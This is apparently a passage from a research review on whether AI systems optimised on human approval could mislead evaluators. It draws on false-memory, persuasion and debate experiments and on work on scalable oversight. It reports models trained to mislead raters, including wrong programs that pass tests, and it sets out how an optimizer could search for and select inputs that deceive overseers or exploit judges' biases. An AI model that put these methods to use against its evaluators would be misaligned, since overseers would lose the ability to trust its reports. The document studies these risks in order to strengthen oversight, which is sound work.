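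Those simulated users followed their instructions, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects training outcomes, not how common it is. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users probably do reward bad answers, and that this is enough to produce the result. They also note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can learn what works on raters on average but cannot pick out the one who is easiest to mislead. This protection disappears when raters talk to the model themselves, because they may reveal things about themselves in the conversation.

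### Persuasion experiments from 2026

Wen's and Williams's experiments date from 2024 and used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here used newer models and real people, but the chatbots were following researchers' instructions, so the results do not show whether training on approval still has the effect that Wen and colleagues measured.

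People can prefer a chatbot that misleads them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who talked to the version that promoted the theory rated their chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who talked to the version that argued against it.

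Nobody trained a model on those ratings, but doing so would have favoured the version that promoted conspiracy theories, which is the risk Christiano and colleagues described in 2018.

Other results from the same experiments are more reassuring. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind than arguing for one, and telling the chatbot to use only accurate information greatly reduced how persuasively it promoted a theory. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Talking to the promoting chatbot had little effect on the mock social media posts that people wrote, whereas talking to the debunking one improved them considerably.

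Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them may help too, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that this disclosure reduces persuasion. But people have to take in the disclosure, and only 79% of those who received it remembered it at the end, compared with 98% of those who received the plain AI label.

Persuasion experiments measure how far people change their opinions, and a changed opinion is not a false memory. A man who opposes a road toll may come to support it after talking to a chatbot, yet correctly remember both his earlier opinion and what the chatbot told him. His new opinion may also be the better one. Researchers can identify false memories by comparing people's answers with a film or a parent's account, but they have nothing similar to show which view of a road toll is wrong.

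The conspiracy experiments fall between changing opinions and implanting memories. The claim that a government staged an event is about what happened and can be false, but nobody in those experiments claimed to remember the staging. An evaluator can likewise be talked into liking a bad design, believe that a test took place when it didn't, or remember seeing results she never saw. Persuasion rates are evidence mainly about the first of these errors.

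### Which studies searched for misleading inputs

Chan's chatbot adapted to each person's answers, but the researchers did not compare different sets of instructions and keep the ones that misled the most people. They varied the instructions at random only to make the conversations less repetitive, asking for extra detail 80% of the time and for emphasis on the detail's importance 20% of the time. GPT-4 had been trained on human ratings before they used it, but not on ratings of how well it misled witnesses.

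| Study | Source of the misleading text | Search for effective text | People judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-4 with fixed instructions | No | 200 |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *Slip Through the Chat* | GPT-4o, told to mix in false points | No | 180 |
| Zindulka and colleagues | None | No | 184 |
| *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* | Chatbots told to argue for a theory | No | 3,996 |
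| Wen and colleagues | Models trained on predicted ratings or two simple tests | Yes, against a stand-in for people | 45, after training |
| Williams and colleagues | Models trained on simulated users' ratings | Yes, against simulated users | None |

The experiment by Wen and colleagues came closest to the situation of a human evaluator. The training used only the rating models or the two tests, never the 45 evaluators' judgements, but the resulting outputs also misled the evaluators. In the programming task, the model produced wrong programs that passed tests the evaluators wrote later. Neither training experiment rewarded a model for making someone misremember an event, and the studies that measured memory did not train a model.

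## What the rates imply for an evaluator facing an optimizer

Psychologists have measured how often their own scripts mislead people, and AI researchers have measured what happens when a model learns from approval. Nobody has yet let an optimizer search for the input most likely to leave an evaluator with a false belief about the past. Simple probability can connect the two sets of measurements, as long as its assumptions are clear.

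### Why a study's rate is a floor

Let f(x, h) be the chance that input x leaves person h with a particular false belief. The input could be a sentence, a doctored photograph or a script for a series of interviews. A study that uses one script, x₀, with many people estimates the average of f(x₀, h) over those people.

An optimizer can choose other inputs. If it has to send everyone the same one, the most it can achieve is the highest average that any single input reaches. If it can pick an input for each person, it can achieve the average of each person's own maximum. These quantities have a fixed order:

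average over h of f(x₀, h) ≤ max over x of [average over h of f(x, h)] ≤ average over h of [max over x of f(x, h)]

The left-hand step holds because x₀ is one of the inputs to choose from, so the maximum over those inputs can't be lower than the value at x₀. The right-hand step holds because the input that works best on average can't mislead any one person more often than the input that works best on that person.

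Suppose a company's reviewers fall into two equal groups, and only two misleading inputs exist.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Input B | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| The better input for each group | 60% | 70% | 65% |

A psychologist who happened to test input A would report a rate of 35%. An optimizer that found the better single input would reach 45%, and one that could tell the groups apart would reach 65%.

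The inequality follows from the definition of a maximum, but applying it to false-memory studies is an inference that the psychologists don't make. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes the nearest published argument. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Irving and Askell propose testing this scheme with people in all three roles. They warn that "an experiment that picked debaters at random might conclude that honest behavior won", because more practised debaters could learn to lie successfully. Experimenters could train the debaters and keep those who win most often, but they couldn't rule out a better strategy.

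Loftus wrote the shopping mall story to show that planting such a memory was possible, and nobody knows how close it comes to the most effective story, either. The pooled analysis of misinformation experiments suggests that hand-written suggestions vary a lot in how well they work. Its figures imply that about one comparison in twenty has nearly three times the average effect.

### When the floor holds

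The argument holds only if the optimizer can send x₀. For many evaluators, the optimizer cannot send many of the scripts used in false-memory research.

| What the researchers used | What an optimizer would need | Where an AI system would have it |
|---|---|---|
| A false detail inside a written account | Text that the evaluator reads | Wherever the system reports on its own work |
| A chatbot that confirms wrong answers | A conversation with the evaluator | Where testers talk to the system, but not where raters compare two finished answers |
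| Doctored film of something the person did | A recording that the evaluator accepts as genuine | Where the system supplies or can edit the recordings |
| A relative's story, followed by interviews | The word of someone the evaluator trusts, and contact over weeks | Rarely |

Experiments that put a false detail in a text are closer than the Irish mall study to the situation of a rater who reads one answer and moves on. Their rates are therefore better candidates for a lower bound on how often such a rater would be misled than the mall study's 35% coded rate, which is not a lower bound for that rater.

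A study's rate also carries over to evaluators of AI only if the people and the false claim are similar. A study of students gives a lower bound for students, and trained reviewers may do better or worse. An AI system gains nothing from an evaluator's false memory of getting lost in a shop, so the mall rates matter only if a similar story about, say, a finished safety test would work about as well, which nobody has checked.

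The floor is the true rate, which a small study can overestimate. Loftus and Pickrell's 25% came from 24 people and is compatible with a true rate of 10%, so 10% is the safer floor. The raw rate also includes people who would have held the belief anyway. Subtracting that baseline from every rate leaves their order unchanged and gives a floor for the share of people the input misleads.

Even when all this holds, the floor applies to the best available input, which a real system may never find. If honest answers earn the highest ratings, training will settle on those instead.

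### A hundred tries

Suppose that 1% of the inputs a system might produce would mislead most people who read them. A researcher who writes a single script has a 1% chance of writing one of these. A system that tries 100 inputs has about a 63% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and with 300 tries the chance is 95%.

The system also has to recognise the strong input after drawing it. Suppose that strong inputs mislead 80% of raters and ordinary ones mislead 10%, and that the system has drawn 99 ordinary inputs and one strong one. It shows each input to one rater and keeps those that mislead the rater, which leaves about 11. It then runs two more rounds on the remaining inputs, using a new rater for each input each time. The strong input survives all three rounds about half of the time, while at least one of the 99 ordinary inputs does so only about one time in ten. The whole search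 takes about 112 ratings.

The 1% figure is invented, and the argument depends heavily on it. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano tries to estimate how rare dangerous messages are. Someone writing a query every 30 seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people could produce two million a year. He would be surprised if 100 million random queries included one that turned a careful, well-briefed overseer against the task, but he would not feel safe assuming that 10³⁰ queries include none. He also suspects that a little selection would find such attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. An attack that random sampling finds once in 100 million queries would then take between 100,000 and 10 million queries to find.

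Christiano's estimate concerns messages that make a person stop cooperating. Giving someone one false belief is a much smaller effect, and inputs that do it seem to be much more common. O'Donnell and colleagues tried out 14 false details for their bank robbery experiment and had to drop only two for having almost no effect. So someone can be confident that no short message will make an overseer stop cooperating and still expect that many short messages could misinform one.

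### A hundred judgements

A tree of human copies could quickly reach 100 judgements. One person splits a question among nine copies, and each of them splits their part among ten more, which makes 1 + 9 + 90. Suppose each judgement has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and any single error makes the final answer wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the final answer is wrong about 87% of the time.

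The assumption that one error makes the final answer wrong is often too strict. A wrong estimate of one small cost may not change which transport plan is cheaper, and a copy higher up may notice a figure that looks absurd. If only half of the errors matter, the final answer is wrong 63% of the time.

Repetition also helps. If three copies make each judgement and the majority decides, the error rate per judgement drops from 2% to about 0.12%, and the tree fails 11% of the time instead of 87%. This requires the copies to err independently. If any message that misleads one copy misleads all three, the tree still fails 87% of the time.

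The 2% is also unreliable against an optimizer, because it is an average over ordinary messages. The optimizer needs to mislead only one copy, and it can direct its effort at the judgement where people are weakest. If 99 judgements in a tree never fail and one fails 60% of the time, the average error rate is 0.6%, but an optimizer that finds the weak judgement succeeds 60% of the time.

### Five votes

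Suppose instead that five people judge the same output and the majority decides. If each has a 30% chance of accepting a false claim, and they err independently, three or more accept it 16% of the time. If whatever misleads one misleads all, the majority accepts it 30% of the time, the same rate as a single evaluator. A real panel's rate will usually fall between these figures.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy if single judges prove too biased. Irving and Askell add, from Condorcet's jury theorem, that a majority vote turns slightly good judgement into very good judgement but makes slightly bad judgement worse. In one of the tests by Wen and colleagues, people approved 65% of the trained model's wrong answers. If five people voted on each of these answers and each independently had a 65%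 chance of approving it, the majority would approve 76%.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence. Suppose five experiments support the claim that an AI system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. The chance that all five mislead is 0.24% if their errors are independent, but 30% if they all depend on one assumption and mislead only when it is false. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that people are bad at judging how much such errors overlap, and that AI-written research will make the problem worse. Copies of one AI system tend to make the same mistakes because they share their training, and they can produce more studies than anyone can check for hidden connections.

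### Thirty people in a hundred, or thirty times in a hundred

When a script misleads 30% of participants, it may be that 30% of people would fall for it every time and the rest never would. Or everyone may be equally susceptible and fall for it three times in ten, depending on mood, attention and luck. A study that tests each person once can't distinguish these cases, because both produce a rate of 30%.

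Which is true matters a great deal for a panel of copies of one person, but it hardly matters for a panel of strangers. Five people drawn at random each have a 30% chance of being misled, independently of one another, so the majority is wrong 16% of the time.

| If every copy of one person receives the script | Susceptibility is a fixed trait | Susceptibility is chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| A single copy believes it | 30% | 30% |
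| Most of five copies believe it | 30% | 16% |
| At least one of 100 copies believes it | 30% | almost 100% |

If susceptibility is a trait, the copies of Christiano's imaginary Hugh in HCH either all resist the script or all fall for it, so the result depends on who is chosen and adding copies doesn't help. If each copy's response is a matter of chance, voting among copies helps, but a tree that one error can spoil will almost certainly fail. The table is an inference from the rates in the false-memory studies, none of which was designed for this purpose.

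In the trait case, a company could test Hugh and replace him if he failed, but the test would cover only the script that the company tried. Suppose that five scripts each mislead 30% of people. If the same people fall for all five, the other 70% are safe whichever script the optimizer sends. If falling for one script is independent of falling for the others, 83% of people fall for at least one. An optimizer that can find each person's weakness would then mislead 83%, although a study of any single script would report only about 30%.

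Limited evidence suggests that different people have different weaknesses. Falling for one kind of suggestion poorly predicts falling for another. In the robbery experiment, at least two-thirds of the people who talked to the generative chatbot accepted one or more false details, so the errors did not all come from a susceptible minority. To tell lasting traits from chance, researchers would have to mislead the same people repeatedly with closely matched suggestions, which is hard because people become wary after the first debriefing.

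Irving and Askell want research on how well people judge by default, whether tests can identify good judges, and whether someone who judges well in one field also does so in others. Their model is the research on "superforecasters", a small group of amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed ahead for years. They expect debate to correct the biases of judges above some threshold of skill and amplify the biases of those below it, though they call this only an intuition. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, names their paper as the inspiration for its own list of open problems in this area.

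### A low error rate on ordinary questions

Testing a judge on ordinary questions can be falsely reassuring for the same reason as testing a single script. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, then examines which questions that fraction refers to. A judge might be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, but AI debaters trained against that judge could steer nearly every question into that 1%. The judge would then be wrong almost every time, even though the 1% error rate was accurate for ordinary questions.

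The post proposes a defence for debates in which one system, Alice, argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may overwrite the human judge's answers to a fraction ε of questions, using a rule he fixes beforehand. Alice can then win only with an argument that survives that many errors anywhere, so nobody needs to know where the judge's mistakes are.

Readers raised two difficulties. Each dispute depends on the answers to a few questions, a tiny share of all possible ones, so Bob might use his allowance on exactly those and defeat Alice when she is right. ε is also hard to measure, because the most important questions have no known answers to check against. One reply was to compare the judge with a larger, more expert team that has more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful, then lower it a little, which would produce a workable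 setting but wouldn't measure how often people are actually wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar effect on the errors in AI-written research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones they miss. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 of every 100 errors, and a system learns to stop making errors like those 90. The work now contains only ten errors, which is a real improvement, but the reviewer catches none of them. Her earlier 90% catch rate doesn't predict how many of the remaining errors she will catch. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it, and they say that people can still fairly easily catch many of the mistakes current systems make.

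### Why the rates may overstate the danger

The people in the experiments, especially the mall studies, were in a much weaker position than the evaluators they stand in for in the floor argument.

| | Participant in a mall study | Person evaluating an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the claim | A close relative | Often only the system |
| What could contradict it | Almost nothing, since nobody recorded the event | The text, the code or the logs |
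| Length of contact | Several weeks | Often a few minutes |
| Expectation | No reason to suspect a trick | The job is to find mistakes |

An evaluator can reread a report to check whether it mentioned a failed test, but an adult can't look up what happened at age five. Many evaluators also start fresh with each output. These evaluators should escape most of the increase that came with repeated interviews in the Irish study. In a tree of copies, for example, each copy sees only its own question, so no copy can spend three weeks imagining the same scene.

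Irving and colleagues make a similar point about a more extreme danger, that a powerful AI system might talk a person into dangerous acts through text alone. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so they propose keeping each statement in a debate short. An attack would then take many statements, and the opposing system would have time to point it out.

Some researchers doubt that people are easy to mislead. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that most propaganda and advertising fails, because people compare new claims with what they already believe and are careful about whom they trust. Research on elections gives his view some support. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general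 elections.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Rereading a report can confirm what it says but not whether it is true, and checking the logs doesn't help if the same system wrote them. Rereading also takes time, which Wen's evaluators didn't have. Starting fresh prevents a false memory from building up, but a fresh copy can't remember catching the same system in a lie yesterday. Suspicion helps, though about a third of the misinformation effect remained after the warnings that Blank and Launay reviewed. As for the missing relative, a system that has been right 99 times gives people a good reason to trust its hundredth claim.

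The evidence about elections transfers poorly to evaluators of AI. Mercier's argument relies on people comparing claims with what they already believe. Most voters already prefer a party and hear from both sides, but an engineer who reads that a test passed last night usually has no earlier opinion about it and little to compare the claim with. His argument is stronger for claims that conflict with something an evaluator knows well.

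### Approval needs only a belief

Most differences between a participant in a lost-in-the-mall study and an evaluator make false memories less likely for the evaluator. But an evaluator can approve a piece of work because of a false belief, without any false memory. In the Irish study, 14% of participants said they remembered getting lost, but 66% remembered or believed it.

People can also form false beliefs without being misled by a relative or interviewed for weeks. When Strange and colleagues showed students false headlines without photographs for four seconds each, 29% said they knew about the event. The headlines were plausible and the students had little reason to doubt them, which may also be true of an evaluator reading a progress report.

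For approval, then, the belief rates are the more relevant lower bound, but the Irish belief rate has no baseline. If, to use an invented figure, 40% of people would say without reading the story that they had got lost in a shop, the story added only 26 of the 66 percentage points. A claim that a particular test passed would probably have a high baseline, since most tests that engineers report do pass.

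Many of these beliefs are also reasonable, such as a manager's belief in a usually reliable report, so choosing cleverer or more careful people would prevent few of the errors. Giving people evidence from a source the system can't influence, such as a test they run themselves, would prevent more, because it would change what is reasonable for them to believe. This recommendation is an inference from the memory research, which tested warnings and debriefing but not independent checks.

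The Irish debriefing corrected most false beliefs within minutes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers from bad judgements because later experiments expose them. But if an evaluator wrongly judges a dangerous AI system to be safe, a company could release it before anyone finds the mistake.

### When an opponent can object

Debate protects the evaluator differently, by giving someone else a reason to point out false claims. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If they are right, an optimizer that searches for misleading inputs faces another that searches for the best objection. The floor argument then no longer applies directly, since the evaluator never sees the misleading input alone.

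Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested part of this with detective stories.

1. In each of four stories, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers told both to stick to the facts of the story.
2. They then had one side rewrite its arguments to exploit a bias. It could frame the case early, use flawed logic, add professional jargon, or simply write more. The other side's text stayed the same.
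3. Six language models judged every debate. The researchers kept a rewritten version only if it moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and moved none away. Otherwise they generated a new one.
4. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a bonus of 50 cents for getting it right.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and it did so whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was reliable on its own.

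Keeping only the versions that moved an AI judge is a mild form of optimization, so the experiment comes closer to the evaluator's situation than most memory studies do. A stronger search might have moved verdicts further, since nobody selected versions by their effect on people or tailored them to individual readers. But no group read unscreened versions, so the results don't show how much the selection added. The other side's text was also left unchanged, so they don't show how much smaller the effect would have been against a good live opponent, who might have pointed out the bad logic.

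Some readers seem to have protected themselves. After giving their verdicts, 30% correctly identified which side had used a biased style. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Readers who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Both differences may have other explanations. People who had already rejected an argument would find it easier to call it biased, and the physical evidence may have been clearer in some of the stories.

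People were also more likely to choose the rewritten side when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%). Liu and colleagues also report that people were more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%), but this compares two of the four stories with the other two, which may just have been harder. Debate organisers can alternate who goes first, but a system that writes a report by itself chooses the order of everything in it.

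Other experiments with debate have been more encouraging. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges with limited access to a text could use debates to work out the truth about it. They also asked judges for probabilities instead of verdicts, so that judges could express uncertainty. An unsure judge who reports 55% gives an optimizer much less to exploit than one who has to choose a winner.

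Such methods may succeed partly because the judges know things that the models don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), found that this was probably true of earlier work in which simple ways of helping people check AI output had seemed to succeed. As models improve, evaluators will have less of this extra knowledge with which to catch false claims.
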